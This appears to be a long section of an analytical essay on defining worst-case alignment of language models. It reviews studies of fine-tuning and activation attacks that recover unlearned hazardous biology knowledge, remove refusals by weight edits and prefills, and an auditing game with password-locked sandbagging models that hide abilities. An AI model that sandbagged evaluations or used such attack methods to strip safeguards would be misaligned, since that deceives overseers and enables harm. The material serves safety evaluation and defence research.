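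### Two lower bounds

The comparison with buildings is imperfect. A beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold five, but a model that has withstood one fine-tuning run may still give way to a prompt. Let C be the class of all prompts, and D the larger class that also includes changes to activations and weights. Let s be the highest misbehaviour rate that a tester finds with prompts, and t the highest that they find with tampering. Then

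s ≤ W(M, C) ≤ W(M, D), and t ≤ W(M, D).

Neither statement shows that t is above W(M, C). W(M, D) is an upper bound on W(M, C), but if D includes every weight change, W(M, D) is 1 for all models, so the bound is uninformative. The tester's t is only a lower bound on W(M, D). The tester can use t as an upper estimate of W(M, C) only if tampering tends to find worse behaviour than any prompt would, which is an empirical question.

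There is some reason to expect this, because a search over text has to swap one token for another, while a search over weights can make many small changes at once in whichever direction helps most. In Che and colleagues' experiments, the gradient-based prompt searches needed thousands of runs of the model, while the fine-tuning attacks needed at most 50 training steps.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

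Che and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with eight unlearning methods, which are meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone build a weapon. They saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and added one published model, for a total of 65. They measured the remaining knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 0.25.

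They then attacked every model in 11 ways. Of the five input attacks, three were automated searches for text to add to the question, one had another language model propose and revise the text, and one was a handwritten prompt. Two of the six tampering attacks altered activations, one deleted 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model, in one case on harmless, unrelated text. Each attack had to use the same change for every question, so that the change could not simply contain the answer.

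Of the unlearning methods, representation rerouting best balanced forgetting with general usefulness. It trains a model so that hazardous topics no longer produce their usual activations. It reduced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.26, close to guessing. The best input attack raised accuracy to 0.28, and the best tampering attack raised it to 0.66. Someone who had tested only prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was practically gone.

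Fine-tuning recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every unlearning method that had left the model otherwise useful. Che and colleagues report that this took no more than 16 training steps, although their listed settings also include runs of 25 and 50. For six of the eight methods, a single step on biology papers without hazardous content raised accuracy by over 25 points. That step could hardly have taught the model the hazardous facts, so the unlearning had probably hidden them rather than removed them.

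However, fast recovery doesn't prove this. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a mathematical example in which one step of fine-tuning is enough even though the model's earlier training excluded all the relevant data.

### How well tampering predicted prompts

To see whether the attacks had anything in common, Che and colleagues made a table of how much each attack raised each model's accuracy. They then used principal component analysis, which looks for a few combined scores that reproduce most of the table. Three scores accounted for 89% of the variation, so a model's results under some attacks are a good guide to its results under others. But the 65 models are less varied than 65 unrelated models would be, since they all derive from one model and most come in series of eight.

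Among the kinds of tampering, the milder ones best predicted the success of input attacks. Changes to activations, deleted weights and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated positively with that success, though generally less strongly than the input attacks correlated with each other (0.78 to 0.97). When Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict the worst case, the success of the strongest input attack, including tampering among the four raised the correlation between prediction and result from 0.77 to 0.83. Including tampering did not consistently improve predictions of the average input attack's success.

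Fine-tuning on biology papers was more useful as an upper estimate. The table compares the better of two such attacks with several input attacks. It also includes a smaller experiment on nine models that developers had trained to refuse harmful requests or comply with them.

| Models | Input attack | Where fine-tuning did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| 65 unlearned models | Best of the five | 64 of 65 |
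| 65 unlearned models | Private attack from the UK AI Security Institute | 60 of 65 |
| 9 refusal or compliance models | Best of the five | 8 of 9 |
| 9 refusal or compliance models | Cascade, a private attack from the company Haize Labs | Not as a rule |

The two private attacks are the better stand-ins for attacks that nobody has invented yet, and fine-tuning gave a less reliable upper bound on both. The Institute's attack, which most of the researchers could not access, produced five exceptions instead of one. Cascade runs over several turns, while the tampering tests used a single turn. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's but did not generally exceed them, so the upper bound failed for the strongest prompt attack on the refusal-trained models.

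The exception in the third row was the one model trained to comply with any request. Similarly, the Llama model before unlearning scored 0.75 under the best input attack and 0.71 under the best tampering attack. Fine-tuning is good at restoring what earlier training has suppressed, and earlier training had suppressed little in either model.

Even where the estimate held, it was loose. For representation rerouting, the tampering result was 38 points above the best result from prompts. Tampering results also poorly predicted which unlearning method resists prompts best. The method with the second-lowest score under tampering, 0.57, had the third-highest under input attacks.

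### When tampering works

Successful tampering doesn't show that any prompt would have the same effect. For example, fine-tuning can corrupt the network that always gives the same polite refusal, but prompts can't. Mishra and colleagues also prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces the same activations as steering.

An experiment in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) allows a direct comparison, because the researchers knew in advance that a working prompt existed. The paper studies sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. One team trained models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It mixed them with harmless models that had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing the password.

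Prompting did not reliably reveal the sandbagging models' hidden abilities. In the first phase, when the second team could not train the models, it classified only one of the five correctly. Training on a single correct example of a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This tampering uncovered an ability that a prompt could also unlock but that a long search through prompts had missed.

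But training also raised scores by more than any password would have. A sandbagger called Oak scored 13 points higher on a set of hacking puzzles when it received the password, and about 35 points higher after training on one example. A model that wasn't sandbagging gained 10 points on a science test after training, and the second team wrongly continued to suspect it. That team ended the second phase with two of five models classified correctly. When a score rises after fine-tuning, then, a tester can't tell how much of the rise a prompt could have produced.

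### When tampering fails

Resistance to tampering is potentially much stronger evidence. Casper (2025), in *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, a talk about the study of 65 models, argued that robustness to brief fine-tuning can be the basis of a safety case for a closed model. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.)

A model's resistance to tampering can be more informative than its failure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose tampering works on 99% of the models that some prompt can defeat, and on 90% of the models that no prompt can defeat. Before the test, the tester thinks a model is 50% likely to have such a prompt. If tampering works, that probability rises only to 52%, because tampering works on nearly all models. If tampering fails, it falls to 9%. The argument depends on the 99% figure, though. If tampering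 worked on only 90% of the models that some prompt can defeat, neither result would change the probability.

Few models resist tampering, so there is little data on this. In the study by Che and colleagues, the only method that held up well was TAR, which rehearses fine-tuning attacks during training. Its best version reached just 0.36 under the strongest attack. But that version scored 0.12 out of 1 on a conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and often struggled to write fluently. Such a model may resist prompts only because it is bad at answering anything. A safety case would need evidence about useful models that withstand tampering, but the figure of 64 out of 65 comes mostly from models that did not.

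Later work has not made such models easier to find. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models and tried 40 settings for each pair of attack and model. They scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1, and counted only settings that reduced the model's score on a general knowledge test by 10% or less. This limit matters because tampering can make a model willing to answer harmful requests but incompetent. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the general test from 59% to 18%.

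Every model, including five that researchers had specially hardened, scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. In a preliminary test of larger models, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 after fine-tuning, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the vulnerability to tampering is not limited to small models. Hossain and colleagues measured only tampering, so their results don't show whether it predicts how well prompt attacks work on larger models, as it did on the 65 small ones.

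A model can also resist tampering and still produce hazardous answers when prompted. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text from which they had filtered out hazardous biology. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, far more than earlier defences could. But the filtering did not teach the models to refuse questions about hazardous biology, so they still did well on them when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

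This is a mild failure if the user supplied the passage, since they already had the information. It is more serious if the model can find such passages itself by searching the web, although O'Brien and colleagues note that the user could often have run the same search. Adding a form of representation rerouting to the filtered models made them resist these prompts too, but no defence worked against fine-tuning combined with a helpful passage.

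Resistance can also mean that the tester chose the wrong kind of tampering. During the sandbagging game, the second team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking puzzles, so it trained Oak on other tasks instead. The team saw no improvement on the puzzles and concluded that Oak was harmless. But Oak was hiding its ability only on those puzzles, and training on other tasks hardly affected the hiding.

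### Knowledge and willingness

Most of the evidence for using tampering in this way concerns a model's knowledge, whereas a definition of alignment concerns its behavior. Extensive knowledge of dangerous viruses isn't a flaw in a model that never misuses it. Even within biology, the predictions carried over poorly to another test. Che and colleagues found that, once they accounted for ordinary scores, most tampering attacks on the original test did little to help predict results on a separate biology test from the UK AI Security Institute. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that some of their attacks on activations taught the models tricks for picking the right option, because the same attacks failed when the prompt omitted the options.

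A successful attack that uses brief fine-tuning is better evidence of hidden knowledge than of hidden bad conduct. A few training steps can't teach a model much virology, so if it answers virology questions afterwards, it probably knew the answers already. But ten examples were enough to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply in 2023, and its willingness may have come from those examples rather than from anything a prompt could have brought out.

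The nine-model experiment came closest in the study to testing conduct. It found no clear correlation between the results of tampering and those of the five input attacks, though nine models are too few to rule one out. The milder tampering attacks may be better tests of conduct. Deleting some weights or training on harmless, unrelated text gives a model no examples of misbehaviour to copy, so if it then starts helping with harmful requests, the tendency was more likely there before. In the experiments on knowledge, only these two attacks still gave results that clearly correlated with those of the Institute's private attack.

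## Can the line be drawn by what an intervention does to the model?

Whether an intervention counts as a context could depend on what it does to the model, rather than on who has access to the model. If it depended on access, a leak would change whether a model counts as aligned even though the model had stayed the same. Tests on an altered model can help predict how the original responds to prompts, but they don't settle which behaviour "aligned" should cover.

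At least three principles draw the line by what an intervention does to the model. Under the fixed-weights principle, an intervention is a context if it leaves the weights unchanged. The dispositional principle, which comes from philosophers' work on properties such as fragility, counts an intervention as a context if it leaves in place whatever underlies the model's behaviour. Under the reasons principle, a context has to work by giving the model something to consider, such as a fact, an instruction or an argument.

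### Prompts that move into the weights

The easiest principle to apply is that an intervention counts as a context only if it leaves the model's weights fixed. Prompts, system prompts, prefills and steering vectors count, and fine-tuning doesn't. The proof that all models tie on worst-case alignment doesn't apply under this principle, because it relies on unrestricted weight changes.

However, developers can move the effect of a prompt into the weights. In context distillation, they train a copy of a model to reply without a prompt c the way the original replies with it. If P is the original and P′ the copy, training brings P′(y | x) as close as possible to P(y | c, x) for replies y to many requests x. *Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) calls safety and alignment prompts prime candidates for distillation, since they otherwise have to accompany every request. According to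 *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), one early line of work distilled fixed texts such as a persona or a constitution (a written set of principles for the model).

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of the method to system prompts. The copy writes its own reply without the prompt, and training moves its probability for each token towards that of a model with the prompt. One prompt was for medical exam questions, and another for a safety task built from data sets of hateful and offensive posts. The table shows accuracy on 500 test items.

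| Model and task | No system prompt | System prompt in the input | System prompt trained into the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 68.4% | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, safety | 70.7% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, safety | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.1% |

The trained copies did better than the prompted models, so the two aren't exactly equivalent, though the copies had also practised on the tasks for 50 training steps. But both changed in the same direction, and the fixed-weights principle counts the prompt as a context while excluding the training. Under that principle, an instruction to help anyone who asked about poisons would count against the model if it were given in the system prompt, but not if it were trained into the weights.

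Distillation mainly undermines the idea that the line separates two kinds of behaviour. It is a smaller problem for the principle itself because, as with moderate steering, leaving out the weight change barely lowers the worst-case rate W if a prompt with nearly the same effect is already in the context class.

It can also be reasonable to treat the two versions differently. Suppose two companies use the same safety prompt, but one places it before every conversation and the other trains it into the weights. A tester or operator who replaces the system prompt with their own removes the first company's protection but not the second's.

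### Add-ons that last for one request

The meaning of "unchanged weights" is also unclear, because a developer can store a low-rank correction as a small separate file, and a server can add it to the weights for one request and then remove it.

Charakorn and colleagues built a network that reads a document once and produces such an add-on in less than a second. The language model can then answer questions about the document without the text in its input. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the model's score with the add-on was 82.5% of its score with the text. In a simpler test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long document. With the add-on, a model that can read about 8,000 tokens recalled the number almost perfectly from documents of up to 40,000 tokens.

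If "unchanged" refers to the file on disk, the add-on counts as a context. But so does any fine-tuning that a developer packages the same way, and the proof of a tie would apply again.

If "unchanged" refers to the weights used to compute the reply, the add-on doesn't count as a context, even though pasting the document into the prompt would have produced similar answers. This reading is safer, but it still has odd results. Charakorn and colleagues found that their network can learn to produce a compressed version of the data that the model normally stores while reading a prompt. Supplying this data leaves all the weights unchanged, so whether the document counts as a context would depend on the format in which the software delivers it.

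*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) describes the reverse conversion, in which a trained weight update is turned into what it calls steering prompts, with nearly identical accuracy and no change to the model's parameters. *Why Steering Works* (2026) classifies steering as a special case of changing parameters while the model runs.

### Every prompt as a change to the weights

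Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer layer as a particular change to the layer's feed-forward weights. This seems to count more directly against the fixed-weights principle.

For example, suppose a layer multiplies its input by a single weight of 4. Without the prompt, attention passes it 2, so the output is 8. With the prompt, attention passes it 3, so the output is 12. The layer could also have produced 12 without the prompt if its weight had been 6.

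In a real layer, the weights form a matrix W (not the worst-case rate), and the inputs are vectors. If z is the input without the prompt and z′ the input with it, the equivalent change is

ΔW = W(z′ − z)zᵀ / ‖z‖²,

because (W + ΔW)z then equals Wz′.

In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) extended the result to the designs behind models such as Gemma and Llama, and to all of a model's layers together. In one test, they asked small Gemma 3 models for a Mars weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. They then deleted the request and recalculated the weights before each new token. The altered models generated the same tokens as the originals had with the request.

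When a model reads a prompt, its weights stay the same, though its output matches that of a model with altered weights. Dherin and colleagues call these weight changes implicit because no computer carries them out. The principle can therefore still separate prompts from interventions that change the weights.

The formula also suggests a better defence of the line. The original weights W appear on its right-hand side, and the weights of the attention layer determine how a prompt turns z into z′, so the model itself determines which weight change a prompt amounts to. If its attention layers ignored the prompt, z′ would equal z, and the change would be zero for every prompt. Someone who fine-tunes without restriction can choose any ΔW. The proof of a tie depends on that freedom, so the equivalence doesn't extend the proof to prompts.

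But this defence doesn't help with steering, which the fixed-weights principle counts as a context. Unlimited steering vectors can determine the reply while the original weights are still running, so steering still produces the tie that the principle prevents for weight changes.

### Packed glasses and self-switching wires

Philosophers have a similar problem with dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. A fragile glass is disposed to break when struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. On the obvious analysis, a thing has a disposition if and only if it would give the response when it received the stimulus. A worst-case definition of alignment resembles a long list of such conditionals, one for each context.

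Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls this the simple conditional analysis and rejects it, crediting the refutation to C. B. Martin, who published it in 1994. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, connected to a wire. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct a current when a conductor touches it. The device senses the touch and at once makes the wire dead, so the wire is live beforehand but wouldn't conduct. It can also do the reverse and make a dead wire live as soon as a conductor touches it, so a wire that was dead beforehand would conduct. A disposition that would disappear when tested is finkish, and so is the lack of a disposition that would appear when tested.

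Masks are different because they leave the disposition in place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives the example of a glass in protective packing, which would survive a blow but is still as fragile as ever. It traces the idea to Johnston's *How To Speak of The Colors* (1992) and to Bird (1998). Bird calls masks antidotes, since a poison is still poisonous even if someone survives it by taking an antidote.

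*Antidotes all the way down?* (Bird 2004) illustrates the difference with an irascible man who wants to avoid getting angry. A fast-acting drug that makes him placid temporarily removes his irascibility, as a fink would. If he bites his tongue instead, he is still irascible and has only interfered with how it normally shows.

Lewis repaired the analysis by requiring the thing to keep the property that underlies its disposition. On his account, slightly simplified, a thing has the disposition if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and the thing kept B for long enough, the stimulus and B would together cause the response. An intrinsic property belongs to the thing itself and not to its surroundings. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who would strengthen a fragile glass as soon as anyone struck it. The glass is still fragile, because it has the same structure as other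 glasses from its production line and would break if it were struck and kept that structure. The dead wire isn't live, because it has no such property until the device supplies one.

Lewis considered holding all of the thing's intrinsic properties fixed instead, but then a glass couldn't bend or vibrate when struck, so it couldn't break.

### The analogy with a language model

These works are not about language models, so applying their ideas here is an argument by analogy. The natural candidate for B is the model's weights, or some feature of them, and text is the stimulus. Activations correspond to the vibrations in the glass, and must change for the model to respond at all. User prompts, system prompts and prefills therefore all count as contexts.

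Fine-tuning can give a model a disposition it lacked, much as the device makes a dead wire live. If someone trains a model to help poisoners, the trained model's behavior doesn't show that the original was disposed to help them. Likewise, melting a glass doesn't show whether it was fragile.

Classifiers that block harmful replies are like packing, because they prevent damage without changing the model. A provider that switched to a safer model whenever a dangerous request arrived would be like the sorcerer. In both cases, the product could be safe even if the original model were still badly disposed. Lewis also assumes that exact duplicates are disposed alike if they are subject to the same laws of nature. On that assumption, a copy of a model on a thief's computer is as aligned as the copy on the company's servers.

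Unlike the fixed-weights principle, the dispositional principle requires only B to stay the same, not every weight. A glass remains fragile if someone paints it red. Similarly, suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model to format letters without changing whatever makes it give in to flattery. If the tuned model then gives in to flattery, that is evidence about the original. Context distillation might also leave B unchanged and only build the stimulus into the model, in which case the result would still count.

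But fine-tuning could also remove the original basis and supply a new one that happens to produce the same behaviour. Lewis describes a fragile glass that, when struck, would lose the basis of its fragility and gain a different one. He argues that its breaking would not manifest the fragility it had before. To tell whether this has happened in a model, a tester would have to find the original basis among billions of weights. Researchers have found a direction that controls refusal in some chat models, but most behaviours have no known basis that simple.

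### Is misalignment like fragility or like a lethal virus?

Steering is the hardest case for the dispositional principle. It leaves the weights unchanged, so it seems to meet Lewis's requirement, but something outside the model may have produced the behaviour.

Lewis discusses a similar case, in which a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck. A character called the Hater of Styrofoam hears the sound, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would end up broken if struck, yet calling it fragile would be misleading at best. Lewis's explanation is that fragile things break through a certain direct and standard process, and this dish doesn't. Other words for dispositions, such as "lethal", have no such condition. People call HIV a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the body's defences against other infections.

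Whether steering counts therefore depends on whether "misaligned" is more like "lethal" or "fragile". If it is like "lethal", a model is misaligned whenever it outputs harmful text, however that text was produced, so steering counts, and with unlimited vectors practically every model is misaligned. If it is like "fragile", the harmful text has to come from the model's standard processing, so a vector that encodes the whole reply doesn't count. The second reading is better for a definition that is meant to describe the model. But it requires specifying what counts as standard processing, and Bird points out that it may be impossible to list everything that could interfere with a disposition.

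A small vector that only suppresses refusal is more puzzling. If the safety-trained model is like the man who bites his tongue, it was disposed to help with harmful requests all along, and its own tendency to refuse masked that disposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Choi denies that a thing's own properties can interfere with its dispositions in this way, and that several others reject Choi's view. If Choi is right, a model that reliably refuses has no disposition to help, and the vector creates one. If Choi is wrong, the vector may have revealed a disposition the model already had.

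The philosophy of dispositions also offers a way to avoid triviality, but a worst-case definition can't use it. Manley and Wasserman, whose view the encyclopedia describes, propose that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of cases. A steel bar isn't fragile just because some blow would break it. If alignment worked this way, a rare bad prompt wouldn't make a model misaligned. But the definition would then depend on how common bad contexts are instead of how bad the worst one is. It would also need a way to measure proportions, which is hard when there are infinitely many cases.

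### Giving the model something to weigh

The reasons principle excludes steering more cleanly, since a steering vector gives the model no fact, instruction or argument to assess. Bigelow and colleagues likewise treat only prompts as evidence. But in their account prompts and vectors shift the same odds, so the model's answer alone doesn't show whether a prompt or a vector produced it.

Saying that a model weighs a text need not imply that it has beliefs. One could test whether the text affects the model through its content by rewording or translating it, and then by changing its meaning. If the effect persists when only the wording changes but disappears when the meaning does, the content is probably responsible.

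An automated search can find text that looks like nonsense but makes a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The reasons principle excludes such a string, even though it is a prompt any user can paste into a chat window.

This seems to be the wrong result. A bank clerk who resists every bribe and threat but opens the safe whenever somebody recites a certain nonsense rhyme isn't trustworthy, and the failure is worse because the rhyme gives no reason to open the safe. The conscientious-agent standard for false system prompts leads to the same conclusion, because a string with no information in it can't justify helping with something dangerous. Whether the model had a good reason is relevant to judging its reply, but it is a poor way to decide which inputs to try.

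Text that people can't read may also have content for the model. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) describes training one new token to replace a long system prompt while the rest of the model stays frozen. The token is trained first to carry enough information for the model to reconstruct the original prompt, and then to produce the same behaviour as the full prompt. It can preserve detailed instructions, such as never to reveal that the assistant is an AI. The token seems to give the model an instruction to weigh, though the rewording test can't be applied because the token has no synonyms.

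Ordinary jailbreaks are a bigger problem. The abusive sentences in Wolf and colleagues' framework are evidence about who is writing, but not a reason to be abusive. The same is true of the harmful examples and personas that Millière discusses.

If "something to weigh" includes any evidence about what text is likely to come next, nearly all readable prompts count as contexts. If it includes only considerations relevant to what a conscientious agent should do, many jailbreaks no longer count. A model could then meet the definition of alignment even though a determined user can easily get it to cause harm.

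Under this principle, some weight changes might also count as contexts. The add-on made from a document changes the model's weights, but it gives the model facts to use in its answers, much as a prompt would.

### How the principles treat each intervention

| Intervention | Fixed weights | Dispositions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | Count | Count | Count if they work through their content |
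| System prompts | Count | Count | Count if they work through their content |
| Prefills | Count | Count, if only the continuation is scored | Invented evidence counts, but a bare opening that starts to comply may not |
| Activation steering | Counts | Depends on whether misbehaviour has to come from standard processing | Doesn't count |
| Fine-tuning | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless it preserves the basis of the behaviour | Usually doesn't count, but may if it supplies facts |

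The fixed-weights and dispositional principles both block the proof that unrestricted weight changes make all models tie. The dispositional principle can also block the tie from unlimited steering, if it requires misbehaviour to come from the model's standard processing. But neither principle solves the problem of prompts, because Theorem 1 of Wolf and colleagues is about an unaltered model that reads text normally.

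The reasons principle can reduce the set of prompts, but this doesn't necessarily help. On the broad reading, it removes meaningless strings but keeps the prompts in Theorem 1, because the bad component would itself write those sentences. A model with such a component therefore still fails.

On the narrow reading, those prompts no longer count either, and models may be able to pass. But a good enough reason often makes an action acceptable, so few contexts might remain in which a model could misbehave. The definition could then become trivial in the opposite way, with nearly every model passing, even those that are easy to jailbreak.

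## Does a limit on effort keep the definition from becoming empty?

Instead of excluding whole kinds of intervention, a worst-case definition can count every kind as a context, but only up to a certain cost. Let C_b be the set of all contexts that cost at most b to bring about. A model's worst-case rate at that budget is

W_b(M) = supremum of r(M, c) over all c in C_b.

A tester can report W_b(M) for many budgets b instead of choosing one. The resulting curve never falls as b grows, because a larger budget adds contexts without removing any.

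At a small budget, the score depends on the starting model again. The proof that all models score the same relied on turning any set of weights into any other, which $10 can't cover. For example, two models may both reach a rate of 1 at $10,000 while only one reaches it at $0.10.

Models tie again once the budget is large enough to replace them. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on open-weight image generators, excludes attackers who train a replacement from scratch, because no defence built into the weights could stop them even in principle. Training a small language model from scratch isn't very expensive. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) puts the computing cost at about $26,000 for a model with 4 billion parameters. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), a small fine-tuning run on another model of that size took 29 seconds and cost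 less than two cents. The first cost is more than a million times the second, so models can still differ widely in the budget needed to make them fail.

### Limits on changes to pictures

Research on adversarial images has long used limits of this sort. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Without a limit, an attacker could defeat any classifier by replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog, so researchers cap the size of the change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by up to 8.

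Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, tested five classifiers on a standard collection of small photographs. The table gives the error rates of three of them under attack.

| Largest change allowed | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust-loss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| 4/255 | 99% | 68% | 57% |
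| 8/255 | 100% | 92% | 73% |

Adversarial training gave the best result of all five classifiers at the smallest limit, but the worst of the four hardened ones at the largest. Risse and colleagues also proved that, for any two separate sets of limits, it is possible to construct data and two classifiers so that one does better at every limit in the first set and the other does better at every limit in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 recent papers they looked at reported a single limit, and they knew of no published reasons for the limits usually chosen.

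They recommended publishing the whole curve, as *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) had already proposed. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found that rankings still depend on the limit. Under one measure of size, moving the limit away from a popular benchmark's value shifted 17 defences by at least five places. The paper instead ranks defences by how far the whole curve falls short of the best result at each size.

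Limits on how much an image may be changed have a justification that limits on effort lack. A small change to a picture of a cat leaves it looking like a cat, so the right answer stays the same and a classifier that changes its answer is wrong. A cap on prompt length doesn't separate mistakes from justified responses in this way, because a long prompt can be as poor a reason to help a poisoner as a short one.

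### Two models, two rankings

Suppose model P fails on a 200-token prompt but withstands 500 steps of fine-tuning, while model Q withstands every prompt testers have tried but fails after 10 steps of fine-tuning. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that combining a prompt with fine-tuning gives the attacker no extra advantage.

| Longest prompt | Most fine-tuning | Model P | Model Q |
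|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 5 steps | Passes | Passes |
| 300 tokens | None | Fails | Passes, as far as anyone knows |
| 100 tokens | 50 steps | Passes | Fails |
| 300 tokens | 50 steps | Fails | Fails |
| No limit | No limit | Fails | Fails |

A company that runs a chat app should prefer Q. A company that lets customers fine-tune on harmless data may prefer P, because it is less likely to change by accident. But P's resistance to fine-tuning gives little protection against an attacker, who can use the prompt instead.

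Putting both interventions on one scale gives a single ranking but loses this information. Suppose finding the prompt that makes P fail costs $3 and each training step costs one cent, so that Q fails at ten cents. The combined curve then ranks P above Q, even for the chat app.

P resembles some real models. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) attacked models that researchers had hardened against fine-tuning, without doing any training themselves. They used a simple prefill and an edit to the weights that removes refusals. Success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. The two attacks could also reinforce each other. On one hardened model with 3 billion parameters, the edit alone worked on 41% of requests, the prefill alone on 20%, and both together on 80%. The limit on effort therefore has to apply to the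 total effort of a combined attack, because separate limits on each part would not account for this reinforcement.

### Two points on a real curve

TamperBench, a benchmark Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026, mostly measures the high-effort end of the curve. It tests Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters. The attacks include training on harmless data, several kinds of harmful fine-tuning, and one attack on activations. Under their worst attacks, the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all scored between 0.86 and 0.90 out of 1 for harmful replies, so they differ little at this level of effort.

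In a smaller experiment, Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the data, and tuned two defences against this weaker attack. For one defence, tuning lowered the score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. When they restored the attack to full strength, the defences made almost no difference, and every defended model scored at least 0.82.

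Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often claim their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, whereas outside testers put the best defences at several hundred. Any successful attack gives only an upper bound on the least effort needed to break a model, because someone else may find an easier attack.

### What counts as a training step?

The number of training steps a model withstands depends on the training settings. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (June 2026) objected that earlier studies had chosen these settings almost arbitrarily. They want testers to start from a goal, such as accuracy on school maths problems, and use whichever settings achieve it best, as a company would.

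Researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five harmless data sets, with four combinations of settings for each, and asked them 1,840 unsafe questions after every pass through the data. Harmful replies generally became more common over the first two passes, then less common. A company that trains for accuracy would usually keep the last version, so a test that stopped after one pass would exaggerate that version's risk. The cost curve would also miss the later decline in harmful replies, because W_b records the worst version within the budget.

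Measured safety also depended on the choice of test questions. A Llama model trained on maths problems was safer than the original on one set and less safe on another. A Qwen model trained on multiple-choice questions often answered unsafe questions with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these replies harmful. The most accurate version of this model had a measured rate of harmful replies of 49%, up from 27%, largely because its replies no longer made sense.

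Choosing settings by capability is a good way to estimate accidental damage, but a deliberate attacker will choose the settings that do the most harm. For deliberate attacks, Hossain and colleagues' method of trying many settings and discarding the ones that ruin the model's abilities is more suitable.

Another problem with counting steps is that the count can depend on changes to the model that don't affect its replies. A model's attention layers multiply pairs of numbers called queries and keys. Doubling all the queries and halving all the keys leaves every product, and so every reply, unchanged, but it changes how far each training step moves the model. In an experiment described in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a rescaling of this kind cut the steps needed to restore an erased ability in a small model from 280 to 25.

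The same paper applies the rescaling to the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues and to its unfiltered counterpart. Before rescaling, the filtered model took a median of 150 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the attack's training questions, and the unfiltered model took 125. After rescaling, the unfiltered model took 225, so it looked more resistant even though its replies hadn't changed. These runs lasted only 293 steps, with three random seeds, so they are weak evidence about resistance over thousands of steps. But an attacker can rescale the weights in one quick pass, so a fair measure of the effort an attack needs has to be the lowest across all equivalent versions of the model.

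### Making refusals harder to remove

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) describes a defence meant to stop an attack that takes much less effort than fine-tuning. The attacker estimates the activation direction that controls refusal and edits the weights to remove it. The defence trains the model to produce overlapping activations along this direction for harmful and harmless prompts, while still refusing the harmful ones and answering the harmless ones. The attacker's estimate then captures little of what makes the model refuse.

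They compared INSEP with six other defences on eight open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the five attacks removed refusals by editing weights, and the fifth was a prefill. The overall score rewards low harm, coherent and direct answers, few needless refusals and retained knowledge, so a defence can't do well by breaking the model. INSEP averaged 0.799, compared with 0.563 for the next best defence and 0.469 for the undefended models.

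Extra effort also gained the attacker very little against INSEP. The most thorough attack, an automated search over settings, took 4 to 21 times as long as the simplest one. It raised average harm from 0.455 to 0.820 on undefended models, but only from 0.080 to 0.081 on models with INSEP.

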